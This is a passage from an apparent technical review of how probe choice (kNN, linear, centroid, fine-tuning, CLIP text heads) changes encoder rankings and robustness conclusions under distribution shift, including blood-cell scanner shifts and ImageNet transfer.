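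The averages somewhat favor probes because two of the three target scores are themselves probe scores. On datasets with new categories, such as bird species, kNN accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with ImageNet kNN, 0.95 with ImageNet linear probing and only 0.62 with full ImageNet fine-tuning. The best predictor of fine-tuned accuracy on the target was fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels. Full ImageNet fine-tuning was a worse predictor than either probe, with correlations of 0.73 for new categories and 0.61 for new styles. Marks and colleagues suggest that this is partly because their target datasets are small, so the number of training steps is closer to that of fine-tuning on a fraction of ImageNet than on all of it.

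In their results, an ImageNet linear probe correctly predicted which of two encoders would do better on a task with 1,103 animal species after fine-tuning, but not which would do better frozen. In top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five ranked most likely, the ImageNet probe scored 94.3% on BEiT v2 and 93.1% on the ViT version of DINO. BEiT v2 also led on the species task after fine-tuning, by 89.3% to 83.3%, but a linear probe on the frozen encoders scored only 61.1% on BEiT v2, compared with 74.3% on DINO.

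Under every protocol, rankings carried over less well to new styles than to new categories. Whether the new categories were broad or fine made no notable difference. Encoders may differ in how much they depend on the colours and textures of ImageNet photographs, which an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar bird shares but a sketch mostly lacks. A change of scanner is probably more like a change of style than a change of categories, so the high correlations for new categories are a poor guide to how well rankings will carry over to a new scanner.

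All these correlations are for normalised features. Normalisation makes little difference for some encoders but changes the rank of others. When the task was to identify an animal's genus, normalisation raised a linear probe's top-5 accuracy from 20.5% to 55.9% on SimSiam and from 34.0% to 47.4% on SimCLR, which moved SimSiam ahead of SimCLR.

The kNN and linear probes predict equally well in this setting, so compute is a fair way to choose between them. Marks and colleagues estimate that scoring one ResNet-50 on ImageNet took 0.6 GPU-hours with kNN, 36 with a linear probe and 94 with full fine-tuning. The kNN figure leaves out the CPU time for the neighbour search. Storing the features avoids most of the linear probe's 36 hours. For *PRISM*, a benchmark of eight encoders for pathology images, Koyun (2026) stored the features once, which took about 15 GPU-hours, and then fitted 864 logistic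 probes in under half an hour on one CPU.

Later work on a more varied set of encoders found weaker rank transfer from ImageNet. Stevens (2025), in *BioBench*, compared 46 frozen image encoders on nine ecology tasks, such as recognising animals in camera-trap pictures, and also fitted new probes for each task. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the ecology score was 0.55, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.64. Among encoders with more than 75% on ImageNet it was 0.42, with an interval of 0.15 to 0.65, so it is not certain that the correlation really falls among the better encoders. (Another passage in the paper gives a fall from 0.82 to 0.55.)

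Stevens estimates from these correlations that ImageNet puts about 22% of all pairs of encoders in the wrong order, and about 30% of pairs among the better ones. The estimates use the formula ½(1 − ρ), which is exact for Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) but not for Spearman's ρ. If the scores were normally distributed, Spearman correlations of 0.55 and 0.42 would mean that about 31% and 36% of pairs were in the wrong order, so ImageNet probably misorders more pairs than the paper estimates.

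The correlation is probably lower partly because some of these encoders are specialists. BioCLIP 2, which was trained on pictures of organisms, has an ImageNet accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 86.7% for DINOv2, yet both average 41.7 on the ecology tasks. The encoders in the 2024 study were all pretrained on ImageNet, so none had such an advantage on a target dataset.

### The source-fitted head on a new scanner

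The blood-cell study covers the case where the user has no target labels. Earlier sections gave its results for probes fitted on Acevedo, but Sharma and Tapadiva also used each of their other datasets as the source, which gives twelve source-target pairs across the four datasets. The fourth dataset, which they call Matek, comes from the Munich university hospital. For each pair, they ranked the 15 encoders by macro-F1 on held-out source images and again on target images, once with a logistic-regression probe and once with 1-NN. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the source and target rankings, with the linear probe first and 1-NN second.

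| Source | Target Matek | Target MLL23 | Target Raabin | Target Acevedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acevedo | 0.62 / 0.80 | 0.27 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.34 | – |
| Matek | – | 0.24 / 0.88 | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.68 / 0.86 |
| MLL23 | 0.46 / 0.77 | – | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.20 / 0.66 |
| Raabin | 0.67 / 0.58 | 0.31 / 0.56 | – | 0.53 / 0.62 |

The median correlation is 0.45 for the linear probe and 0.65 for 1-NN. 1-NN has the higher correlation in ten of the twelve pairs, and the linear probe has the higher correlation in the other two, Acevedo to Raabin and Raabin to Matek. With the linear probe, the encoder that ranked first on the source did not rank first on the target in eight pairs.

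Most of 1-NN's advantage comes from one dataset, MLL23. In the six pairs that include it, the mean correlation is 0.32 for the linear probe and 0.72 for 1-NN. In the other six, the means are 0.58 and 0.64, a difference too small to mean much with 15 encoders. In these figures, the linear probe predicts rankings particularly poorly when MLL23 is either the source or the target. The paper describes MLL23 as among the hardest targets for both probes, but the 1-NN correlations average 0.74 when MLL23 is the target, higher than for any of the other three datasets.

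DinoBloom-L explains only part of the low correlation. Its fall from first place on Acevedo to tenth on MLL23 adds 81 to the sum of squared rank differences, which lowers the correlation by about 0.14. The correlation is 0.73 below a perfect 1, so many other encoders must have changed rank too.

Each probe's source ranking was compared with the target ranking under the same probe, so the 1-NN figures show only that 1-NN scores on source data are a fairly good guide to 1-NN scores on target data. They are not evidence that someone who plans to use a linear classifier on the new scanner should choose its encoder by 1-NN.

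The higher correlations also did not lead to better choices overall. With Acevedo as the source, choosing the encoder by its 1-NN score gave a regret of 0.000 on Matek, 0.088 on MLL23 and 0.129 on Raabin. The average regret was 0.072, the same as with the linear probe. Three targets are very few, but these results suggest that a median ρ of 0.65 does not guarantee that the encoder that scores best on the source will do well on the target.

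### Centroid probes and other heads

Sharma and Tapadiva repeated the Acevedo tests with eight heads, all fitted on source data only, to see whether the result depended on one particular linear head. Two were centroid probes, one using Euclidean distance and the other cosine similarity. For the logistic heads, a larger C means a weaker penalty.

| Head | Mean ρ | ρ, MLL23 | ρ, Matek | ρ, Raabin | Source macro-F1 |
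|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.943 |
| Centroid, cosine | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.892 |
| Centroid, Euclidean | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.890 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.990 |
| Logistic, C = 100 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.989 |
| Logistic, C = 1 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.990 |
| Logistic, C = 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.991 |
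| Logistic, C = 0.0001 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.967 |

On average, the centroid probes did no better than the standard linear probe and clearly worse than 1-NN. They did much better than any fitted linear head on MLL23 but worse than most on Raabin. A centroid probe is a linear classifier whose weights are the class means, although Sharma and Tapadiva group it with 1-NN as a head that uses local geometry. The difference on MLL23 therefore depends much more on whether the weights are fitted than on the shape of the boundary.

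Part of the gap between the linear probe and 1-NN in the twelve-pair comparison comes from setting C = 1. With C = 100, the linear probe's mean correlation on these three targets rises from 0.44 to 0.54, and its correlation on Raabin is the highest in the table. A user with only source labels would have no reason to pick C = 100, because source macro-F1 is practically the same for every C from 0.01 to 100.

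This table is the best evidence on how well centroid probes' rankings transfer under shift, and possibly the only direct measurement, but it covers just one source dataset and three targets. Other recent comparisons that include a centroid probe measure accuracy on a single task. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compares classifiers on frozen text features with only a few labelled examples per class. The nearest-centroid classifier and a tuned logistic probe were the two best methods on features from the encoder BGE-large, but the nearest-centroid classifier fell far behind on features from another encoder, E5-Mistral. A centroid probe would therefore tend to rank E5-Mistral lower than a logistic probe would, even without any shift.

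Two probes that agree closely on one dataset can still disagree widely once the data shift, as the blood-cell figures show. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of models for DNA sequences, found a correlation of 0.964 between the scores of a linear probe and those of a small neural network across 11 models and 13 tasks, but both probes were scored on the same data, with no shift. The correlation also pools all the tasks, so some of the agreement may only reflect that the same tasks are easy for both probes. The agreement of 0.99 between kNN and linear probing on ImageNet also comes from a single dataset, so neither result shows that the choice of probe doesn't matter under shift.

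### Reasons for the gap between the two studies

| | Marks and colleagues | Sharma and Tapadiva |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 26, all pretrained on ImageNet | 15, pretrained on various data |
| Target classes | New, except in ImageNet-D | The same five cell types |
| Head on target data | Fitted on target labels | Fitted on source labels |
| Linear probe, ρ | 0.85 (average) | 0.45 (median) |
| kNN probe, ρ | 0.84 (average, k = 20) | 0.65 (median, k = 1) |

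The treatment of the head is probably the most important difference. When heads are fitted on source data, the target ranking also depends on how much a scanner change affects the directions each head uses, which varies between encoders. The ImageNet scores in the 2024 study did not have to predict this effect.

Koyun's comparison falls between the two designs because it keeps the same labels but fits a new head on each dataset. The datasets, PCam and Camelyon17, are both collections of lymph-node images in which the task is to tell tumour from normal tissue. The rankings of the eight encoders agreed with a Kendall's τ of 0.50 to 0.79, depending on how many labels the probes had, which means that 21 to 25 of the 28 encoder pairs were in the same order on both datasets. CLIP and PLIP came last on both, which accounts for a good part of the agreement. Still, this looks more like the 2024 result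 than the blood-cell one, as expected if the transferred head is the main problem.

The spread of source scores also matters. The 26 ImageNet encoders differ widely. With normalised features, for example, linear-probe top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 75.5% for MaskFeat and 94.1% for BEiT v2. In the blood-cell study, the linear-probe scores on Acevedo are so close that a difference of a few images can move an encoder several places. That ranking could not predict much even under a mild shift.

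This kind of saturation may also be one reason 1-NN did better, since its lower average source score (0.943) left more room for differences between encoders. *THUNDER* (2025), which compares 23 encoders on pathology images, found that the gaps between encoders tend to be smaller with linear probing than with kNN. But saturation can't be the whole explanation, because the centroid probes had the lowest source scores of all and no better rank transfer than the standard linear probe. Logistic regression with C = 100 had a source score of 0.989 and did better than both the centroid probes and the standard linear probe.

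Neither study isolates the effect of a scanner. ImageNet and its target datasets differ in almost everything, and the four blood-cell datasets come from different patients and laboratories. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) reduced such differences by scanning the same 384 breast-cancer slides on five scanners. They then ran the images through 14 frozen encoders. Rank correlations for 1-NN, centroid and linear probes on data like these would show whether the MLL23 pattern is due to the scanner.

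### Pretraining exposure, image size and re-standardisation

The target ranking in the blood-cell study also depends on choices unrelated to the probe, such as the pretraining data, which for DinoBloom included images from MLL23. To test how much such exposure could matter, Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned DINOv2-S, a small general-purpose encoder, on labelled images from one dataset and then fitted a new probe on Acevedo. Fine-tuning on Matek raised macro-F1 by 0.28 on Matek and by 0.15 on MLL23, which was not used in the fine-tuning. When they repeated the test with all three targets, each gained between 0.06 and 0.13 more from fine-tuning on its own images than from fine-tuning on the others.

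So exposure can raise an encoder's ranking on one scanner without making it more robust in general. However, the experiment used labels and DinoBloom's pretraining did not, so the size of the effect may not carry over. DinoBloom's poor results on MLL23 are also the opposite of what one would expect from exposure. Its pretraining included every dataset of the four except Acevedo, which is also the main source, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of changing scanners.

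Image size is another such choice. The benchmark gave every encoder images 224 pixels wide, but DinoBloom's default is 518. On a subset of MLL23, the larger size raised DinoBloom-L's score from 0.559 to 0.628 and DinoBloom-S's from 0.643 to 0.698. RedDino, the best encoder on MLL23 at 224 pixels, scored 0.646 at 518. With the larger images, DinoBloom-S would rank ahead of RedDino, and DinoBloom-L, the source winner, would move from tenth to somewhere in the middle of the ranking. It still wouldn't be the best choice on MLL23, but its exact rank depends partly on the image size used for all encoders.

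Correcting the features before applying the head can change the order too. Sharma and Tapadiva's alternative to ordinary re-standardisation, which fails when the class mix is skewed, is called Class-Balanced Re-standardization. It works without target labels:

1. The source-fitted probe predicts a label for every target image.
2. The features of the images in each predicted class are averaged.
3. The average of these class means, with equal weight for each class, replaces the overall target mean. The spread is estimated within the predicted classes.

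The method was tested on three targets with six class mixes each. Macro-F1, averaged over the encoders, rose in all 18 cases, with a mean gain of 0.059. Ordinary re-standardisation had a mean gain of 0.032 and lowered macro-F1 in six cases. With true labels in place of predicted ones, the method's mean gain would have been 0.098, so wrong predictions removed about two fifths of the possible gain. The method is less dependable on small batches. With 16 images and a class mix like that of normal blood, it made the result worse in 46.5% of trials, although the average effect was still positive.

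The gains varied across encoders. They averaged only 0.002 to 0.018 for the DinoBloom family, which also accounted for 15 of the 29 cases in which an encoder got worse. If a hospital re-standardises its features, other encoders would therefore catch up with DinoBloom or move further ahead, so a ranking made on uncorrected features may not hold.

### Ranking encoders with unlabelled target images

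In the blood-cell study, ranking encoders by the source-fitted probe's average confidence hardly worked, although this method would suit a user who has images from the new scanner but no labels. Average confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with true macro-F1 on MLL23 and −0.16 on the other targets, which is unsurprising given how overconfident the probes became after the shift.

Temperature scaling, the usual remedy for overconfidence, divides all of a probe's scores by one number T before they become probabilities. This doesn't change the predicted class, so it can't improve accuracy or the ranking of encoders by accuracy. Fitting T on source data also did little to improve the probabilities. The probes were already well calibrated on the source, so T was close to 1, and the average calibration error on the targets fell only from 0.348 to 0.315. Koyun found source-fitted temperatures harmful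 where a probe transferred badly between pathology datasets. A few target labels help far more. In the blood-cell study, fitting T on 16 labelled target images reduced the error to 0.100, and using 32 reduced it to 0.088.

Sharma and Tapadiva computed another label-free score by averaging the probe's predicted probabilities over all target images and taking the entropy of the result. The entropy is high if the predictions are spread over the five cell types and low if nearly all of them fall in one. The score did well at first, on class-balanced samples of MLL23, where its correlation with true macro-F1 was 0.89 and choosing an encoder by it gave a regret of 0.002, compared with 0.162 for choosing by source accuracy. A failing probe often assigns most cells to one class, which is a reliable sign of failure in a balanced sample.

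Most white cells in normal blood are neutrophils, so a good probe should put most of its predictions in that class. On a sample with that mix, choosing by entropy gave a regret of 0.290, compared with 0.151 for source accuracy. With 80% neutrophils, the regrets were 0.372 and 0.139. The entropy score had benefited on the balanced test because it favors predictions spread evenly across classes, and the evaluators had balanced the classes in that sample.

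On balanced samples, two scores based on how often the encoders' probes agree on unlabelled target images did nearly as well as entropy, with a correlation of 0.88 and a regret of 0.051. Sharma and Tapadiva did not test these scores on skewed samples. The scores may well share entropy's weakness there, since they also tend to favour encoders whose predictions are spread over many classes.

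## When does changing the probe change the conclusion about robustness?

Calling one encoder more robust than another can mean that it has higher accuracy on target data, that it loses less accuracy from source to target, or that it has higher target accuracy than other models with similar source accuracy. These measures can rank encoders differently. Changing the probe also affects them differently, because a new probe can raise source accuracy a good deal while hardly changing target accuracy.

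### Target accuracy, drop and effective robustness

The drop is source accuracy minus target accuracy. It's easy to compute but can be misleading, because a classifier that guesses at random has a drop of zero.

Effective robustness is meant to correct for differences in source accuracy. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, compute it in a way they take from earlier work, including a 2020 paper by Taori and colleagues:

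1. Choose a set of standard models and measure the source and target accuracy of each.
2. Convert every accuracy x to logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. (The paper prints ln 1/(1 − x), which looks like a misprint.)
3. Fit a straight line through the converted points, with slope w and intercept b.
4. For a new model with source accuracy x, read the expected target accuracy off the line and convert it back: β(x) = σ(w·logit(x) + b), where σ is the inverse of the logit.
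5. Subtract β(x) from the model's actual target accuracy.

The method needs the standard models to lie close to a line. Singh and colleagues report that Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues (2021) found such lines for certain supervised models on ImageNet and on iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap pictures of 182 animal species. For the standard models that Singh and colleagues used, R² was 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.96 on iWildCam. It was only 0.50 on Camelyon, the lymph-node images, so effective robustness means little on that dataset.

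Suppose the line has w = 1 and b = −1, and take two encoders:

| Encoder | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Drop | Expected from the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.52 | +0.05 |

A has the higher target accuracy and the smaller drop, but B has the higher effective robustness. The line predicts a loss of about 0.13 for a model that starts at 0.90 and about 0.23 for one that starts at 0.75, so A loses more than expected and B loses less. If B's target accuracy were 0.60, its drop would also be smaller than A's, but A would still label more target images correctly. A hospital choosing between them should use A. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a pretraining method improves target accuracy by more than its effect on source accuracy would predict.

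Singh and colleagues also report relative robustness, the target accuracy of a modified model minus that of a reference model. They consider a method to improve robustness only if both its effective and relative robustness are positive.

The line depends on the choice of head. In the tests with few labels, the standard models are frozen encoders with fitted heads, and a different head could move every point. If someone then evaluates a new encoder with another kind of head, its distance from the line reflects both the head and the encoder.

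### Fine-tuning and linear probing

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared fine-tuning with a linear probe trained on source data, using ten distribution shifts. These included shifts from sketches to photographs and paintings, from satellite images of North America to ones of Africa and Europe, and from ImageNet to four of its variants. The encoders were ResNet-50s pretrained in several ways and, for ImageNet, a CLIP ViT-B/16.

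Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on source data and 59.3% on target data, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Linear probing did better on eight of the ten shifts, but DomainNet (24 points), ImageNet-R (18) and ImageNet-A (18) account for most of the average gap of about seven points. The median gap is 4.5 points. Fine-tuning also did worse on DomainNet's source data, possibly because the training set had only about 20,000 images, so DomainNet is not a clear case of a trade-off between source and target accuracy.

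Kumar and colleagues attribute the lower target accuracy to feature distortion. A small network with made-up numbers illustrates this. Each input has two entries, x₁ and x₂. The pretrained encoder computes one feature, x₁ + x₂, and the correct output is twice that feature. In the source data, x₂ is always 0.

- A linear probe learns the weight 2. This is also correct for target inputs in which x₂ is not 0.
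- Fine-tuning changes the encoder as well, but only its weight on x₁, since an entry that is always 0 produces no gradient. If the head starts at zero and training takes very small steps, the encoder's weight on x₁ grows from 1 to about 1.60 and the head's weight reaches only about 1.25. Their product is 2, so the network makes no errors on source data.
- The encoder's weight on x₂ is still 1, so on target data the fine-tuned network outputs 2x₁ + 1.25x₂ instead of 2x₁ + 2x₂.

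Fine-tuning changes the encoder's features for inputs like those in training but not for other inputs, and the head fits only the changed features. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally, for two-layer linear networks, that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the linear probe's target error becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning, no matter when training stops. In their experiments, they also used target data to choose fine-tuning's stopping point and learning rate, which should favour it. Linear probing, with the same advantage, still led by 67.1% to 61.3%.

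The direct evidence for distortion in real networks is weaker. On Living-17, where the target images show other kinds of the same animals, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by 0.0188 on average and the features of target images by 0.0167. Source features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is only about a tenth of the movement.

The theory suggests fitting the head before fine-tuning, a two-step method called LP-FT. In the small example, a head that starts at 2 makes no errors on the source data, so fine-tuning changes nothing. LP-FT had the highest average accuracy of the three methods, with 85.7% on source data and 68.9% on target data.

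Kumar and colleagues' theory requires a large shift and good features, and fine-tuning did better when either was missing. On CIFAR-10.1, a new test set collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reached 92.3% and the linear probe 82.7%. Fine-tuning also did better on ImageNetV2, another close copy of its source, by 71.5% to 69.7%. Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of feature quality on Living-17 by replacing the MoCo-v2 encoder with the weaker MoCo-v1. The linear probe had the higher target accuracy with MoCo-v2, at 82.2% compared with 77.8% for fine-tuning, but fine-tuning led by 71% to 66% with MoCo-v1.

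The protocol also affects how large the gap between two encoders appears. In these four figures, MoCo-v2 beats MoCo-v1 on target data by 16 points with a linear probe and by about 7 with fine-tuning. Both protocols rank MoCo-v2 first, but the benefit of better pretraining under shift looks more than twice as large with the linear probe as with fine-tuning.

Singh and colleagues later tried LP-FT on more datasets, with mixed results. Their reference model was MSN, a self-supervised ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet. With all of iWildCam's training labels, LP-FT lowered MSN's target accuracy by only 0.2 points, and CLIP with LP-FT was 6.1 points below the reference. On Camelyon, MSN with LP-FT was 7.5 points above the reference, and CLIP with LP-FT was 11.3 points above it.

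### CLIP's text head and a fitted head

CLIP learned from about 400 million pairs of images and captions to give an image and its caption similar vectors, so it can classify images without a head fitted on labelled images. The user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and encodes it with CLIP's text encoder. An image gets the class whose caption vector is most similar to its own. This zero-shot classifier is also a linear head, but its weights come from text rather than source images, so it can't pick up features that happen to predict the labels in the source data.

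Singh and colleagues compared this text head with heads fitted on small numbers of labelled images. The table gives accuracy in percent, source first and target second. Accuracies for the fitted heads are averaged over three training-set sizes, which on ImageNet were 1, 5 and about 13 images per class. All image encoders are ViT-B/16s.

| Encoder and head | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
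| CLIP, text head | 67.9 / 57.4 | 9.7 / 16.8 | 50.5 / 51.6 |
| CLIP, fitted head | 50.8 / 27.5 | 23.8 / 19.1 | 84.9 / 77.3 |
| MSN, fitted head | 61.4 / 22.8 | 24.8 / 19.7 | 86.4 / 78.8 |
| DINO, fitted head | 56.7 / 22.0 | 27.4 / 19.8 | 86.9 / 84.3 |

On the ImageNet shifts, CLIP with its text head is almost 35 points more accurate than MSN. With a fitted head on the same CLIP image features, the lead falls to less than five points. About 30 points of the lead therefore depend on the text head, and testing CLIP only with a fitted head would have given a very different impression of its robustness.

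With so few labels, the fitted head may be a poor one. Kumar and colleagues fitted a linear head on CLIP's features using all of ImageNet, and it reached 79.7% on source data, about 12 points more than the text head. It averaged 58.1% on four of the shifted datasets. The text head averaged 57.4% on those four plus ObjectNet, so the comparison is rough. Still, the fitted head seems to have gained a lot on source data and little or nothing on target data. The two heads look about equally good by target accuracy, but the text head's drop is about half as large (10.6 points compared with 21.6). Its effective robustness would also be higher when measured against any line that slopes upward.

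On the other datasets, the text head shows that measures that correct for source accuracy can make an inaccurate classifier look robust. On iWildCam, its target accuracy is higher than its source accuracy, so the drop is negative, and its effective robustness is 8.5 points. But its target accuracy is 23.2 points below that of the reference model trained on all the labels. On Camelyon, which has two classes, its accuracy is close to chance on both source and target data, so the drop is about zero.

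More recent results also suggest that CLIP's robustness on ImageNet's variants doesn't extend to medical images. When the 2026 blood-cell study compared 15 encoders using source-fitted linear probes, a small version of CLIP scored lowest after the scanner changed. Both CLIP's features and its head may be poorly suited to cells and tissue, so neither this result nor Singh and colleagues' results for Camelyon show which is the main cause.

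### Heads fitted on few labels

The fitted heads in the table are not all of the same kind. For each dataset, Singh and colleagues tried three heads on the frozen encoders and kept the best:

- logistic regression, the usual linear probe
- a mean-centroid classifier
- Baseline++, which learns one vector per class and scores an input by its cosine similarity to each vector, so the lengths of the vectors have no effect

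Logistic regression matched or outperformed the other probes on both source and target data for ImageNet and iWildCam, while Baseline++ was better on Camelyon. The centroid classifier was not the single best probe on any dataset. The "few labels" settings ranged from one image per class on ImageNet to 15,000 per class on Camelyon.

Choosing the best head for each dataset is sensible for accuracy, but it makes the results harder to compare. For example, the small versions of MSN and DINO rank differently on two datasets. With logistic regression on iWildCam, small MSN is slightly ahead on target data, 20.0% to 19.8%. With Baseline++ on Camelyon, small DINO leads 85.1% to 75.7%. The images are probably the main reason for the reversal, but the head also changed.

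With one labelled example per class, the choice of head often makes no difference. Each class mean is the example itself, so a centroid probe and 1-NN give the same answers. In a two-class task, penalised logistic regression also gives these answers at any penalty strength, provided the penalty excludes the constant b, because its weights point along the difference between the two examples and its boundary lies halfway between them.

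Results from *GENEB*, the 2026 benchmark of models for DNA sequences, fit this. It ranked 11 models on 13 tasks using logistic regression at five penalty strengths, from C = 0.01 to C = 100. The average correlation between the rankings at each pair of strengths was 0.993 with one example per class, 0.805 with ten, and 0.766 with all the training data. With one example per class, C cannot change the classifier's decisions on two-class tasks, so the rankings on those tasks would be the same at every strength even if the features were poor. The stability is therefore weaker evidence than *GENEB* suggests that the quality of the features determines the ranking.

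With all the data, the effect of C was large. The lowest correlation between two rankings was 0.436. LucaOne, a model trained on DNA, RNA and protein sequences, had an average score of 0.614 at its best value of C, higher than any other model reached at any value. At its worst value it had 0.415, which puts it ninth or lower out of 11. (The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

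The number of labels can also change which encoder looks best. In the full benchmark of 40 models, the best model with all the data was not the best with ten examples per class in 8 of 13 task categories. In mouse enhancers, a category of short sequences that regulate genes, Omni-DNA-1B ranked first with all the data but fell from 0.675 to 0.253 with ten examples per class. SPACE fell only from 0.618 to 0.379 and took first place. These rankings changed without a distribution shift, so a comparison that varies both the number of labels and the distribution can't attribute a change in ranking to the shift alone.

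### Evidence that the probe makes little difference

*GENEB* also provides some of the best evidence that conclusions can stay the same when the probe changes. It compared the linear probe with a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 256 units. The correlation of 0.964 given earlier pooled all the tasks, but the correlation between the models' average scores under the two probes was just as high, at 0.973. Among the 11 models, three pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapped places, and the same five models ranked highest under both probes.

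Agreement on single tasks was lower. The median correlation was 0.855, with a range from 0.982 on two tasks to 0.391 on a promoter task and −0.082 on a task on regulatory sequences. *GENEB* attributes the negative value to noise, because the models' scores on that task were very close. This explanation is plausible, and it would apply equally to encoders that all score 0.99 on source data.

Changing the penalty on the linear probe often changed the average ranking more than replacing the probe with an MLP did. Whether a probe is linear may therefore matter less than how strongly it is regularized.

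*TRL-BENCH* (Pang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar agreement for table encoders. When the task was to predict a missing column from the rest of a row, the ranking of 14 row encoders was consistent between a linear probe and an MLP. The effect of changing the probe still varied by encoder. Several encoders trained to repair corrupted rows had clearly lower regression errors with an MLP, while BERT, a general text encoder, did slightly better at classification with a linear probe.

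The agreement disappeared on another task, record linkage, which involves deciding whether two rows from different tables describe the same thing. The table gives F1 scores for three of the encoders on a set of product listings. The cosine readout classifies two rows as a match if their vectors' cosine similarity exceeds a threshold.

| Encoder | Cosine | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransTab | 0.567 | 0.041 | 0.760 |
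| GTE | 0.511 | 0.072 | 0.550 |
| BERT | 0.390 | 0.093 | 0.379 |

TransTab ranks first of 14 with cosine similarity and with an MLP, but only about eighth with the linear probe. Pang and colleagues conclude that the features contain information that the linear probe can't use. On this task, that is because the probe receives the two rows' vectors concatenated, so its score is one number for the left row plus another for the right row. If two products are each listed in both tables, the scores of the two correct pairs have the same sum as the scores of the two incorrect pairs, so no threshold can accept both correct pairs and reject both incorrect ones. The linear probe's ranking on this task is therefore weak evidence of which encoder represents the rows best.

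Neither comparison of linear and MLP probes involved a shift between source and target data. Pang and colleagues come closest in another experiment, which compares two ways of splitting pairs of tables into training and test data. A random split allows the same table to appear in both sets, while a stricter split uses only new tables for testing. For deciding whether one table could be stacked under another, average F1 fell only from 0.853 to 0.820 under the stricter split, and the ten encoders kept nearly the same order (ρ is about 0.98, based on their published scores). For deciding whether two tables could be joined side by side, average F1 fell from 0.736 to 0.523, and ρ is about 0.58. Random vectors scored 0.704 and 0.516 on that task, so most encoders were hardly better than random under either split, and their order may be largely noise. The experiment gives one score per encoder and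 split, so it does not show whether a linear probe and an MLP would react differently to new tables.

Two fitted probes can agree even on shifted data when the conclusion about robustness depends on the probe. Both are fitted to the same labels, so they tend to rely on whatever predicts those labels best. In the earlier example where stain colour varied little within each class, an MLP with enough data would learn nearly the same boundary as the linear head, because the best boundary on source data is a straight line. The two would agree almost perfectly before and after the shift, yet both would lose about twice as much accuracy as the centroid probe. Checking whether the conclusion depends on the probe therefore requires including a probe that uses the source labels differently, as the blood-cell study did with 1-NN, and testing every probe on the target data.

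## Is the weakness in the representation or in the head fitted to it?

When every source-fitted probe loses accuracy on target data, the encoder's features may no longer separate the classes, or they may still separate them along a boundary that the probes did not learn from the source labels. To find out which, researchers can keep the encoder frozen, fit a new head of the same kind on some labelled target data, and compare it with the source-fitted head on other target data.

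Suppose a source-fitted head scores 98% on source data and 60% on target data, and a target-fitted head scores 90% on the same target test set. The drop of 38 points then splits into two parts:

(98 − 60) = (90 − 60) + (98 − 90).

Refitting removes 30 of the 38 lost points, and 8 remain.

The earlier example with nucleus shape and stain colour can produce either result. When the scanner added a constant to every cell's colour value, the fitted head's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 83.6%, and refitting would restore it to 98.7%. When colour stopped separating the classes, the fitted head's accuracy fell to 67.3%, and a refitted head reached only 84.1%. In that case, refitting recovers 16.8 of the 31.4 lost points, and no head could recover the rest.

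### Eight training methods, each with two heads

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) argued in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* that a source-fitted linear head biases the evaluation of encoders, because it can pick up correlations that hold only in the source data. They proposed the target-fitted head as the standard for comparing encoders under shift. They call the gain from refitting the head on target data "linear head bias" and the remaining gap "shift sensitivity".

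They compared eight training methods: ordinary supervised learning, three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and four autoencoders, which learn to compress an image and reconstruct it. They trained each encoder on the source images of the dataset in question, whereas the blood-cell study used general-purpose encoders.

The MNIST-CIFAR dataset joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a plane. Each digit always appears with the same class of photograph in the source data, but the pairing is random in the target data. When the task was to classify the photograph, heads fitted on source data scored about 51% on target data for all three encoder families, which is chance level. With heads fitted on target data, the self-supervised encoders averaged 86.1%, the autoencoders 79.9% and the supervised encoder 51.5%. Refitting therefore recovered about 35 of 48 lost points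 for the self-supervised encoders and less than one for the supervised encoder. The supervised encoder's features apparently contained almost no information about the photographs that a linear head could use.

This result is not evidence of a flaw in the source-fitted heads, since the source labels fit the digits and the photographs equally well. The dataset is also extreme. On a similar set of coloured shapes, the supervised encoder recognised shapes poorly only when colour predicted shape perfectly in the source data. With any weaker correlation, a refitted head on its features recognised the shapes perfectly.

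Shi and colleagues also used two real datasets. One is Camelyon17, the lymph-node images, where the target images come from a hospital that is not in the source data. They fitted the new head on a tenth of the target images and tested it on the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent. The source accuracies and the source-fitted results are calculated from their published gains and gaps.

| Encoder | Source | Target, source-fitted | Target, target-fitted |
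|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 93.1 | 84.4 | 92.7 |
| BYOL | 91.3 | 79.6 | 89.9 |
| Supervised | 90.3 | 79.4 | 86.8 |
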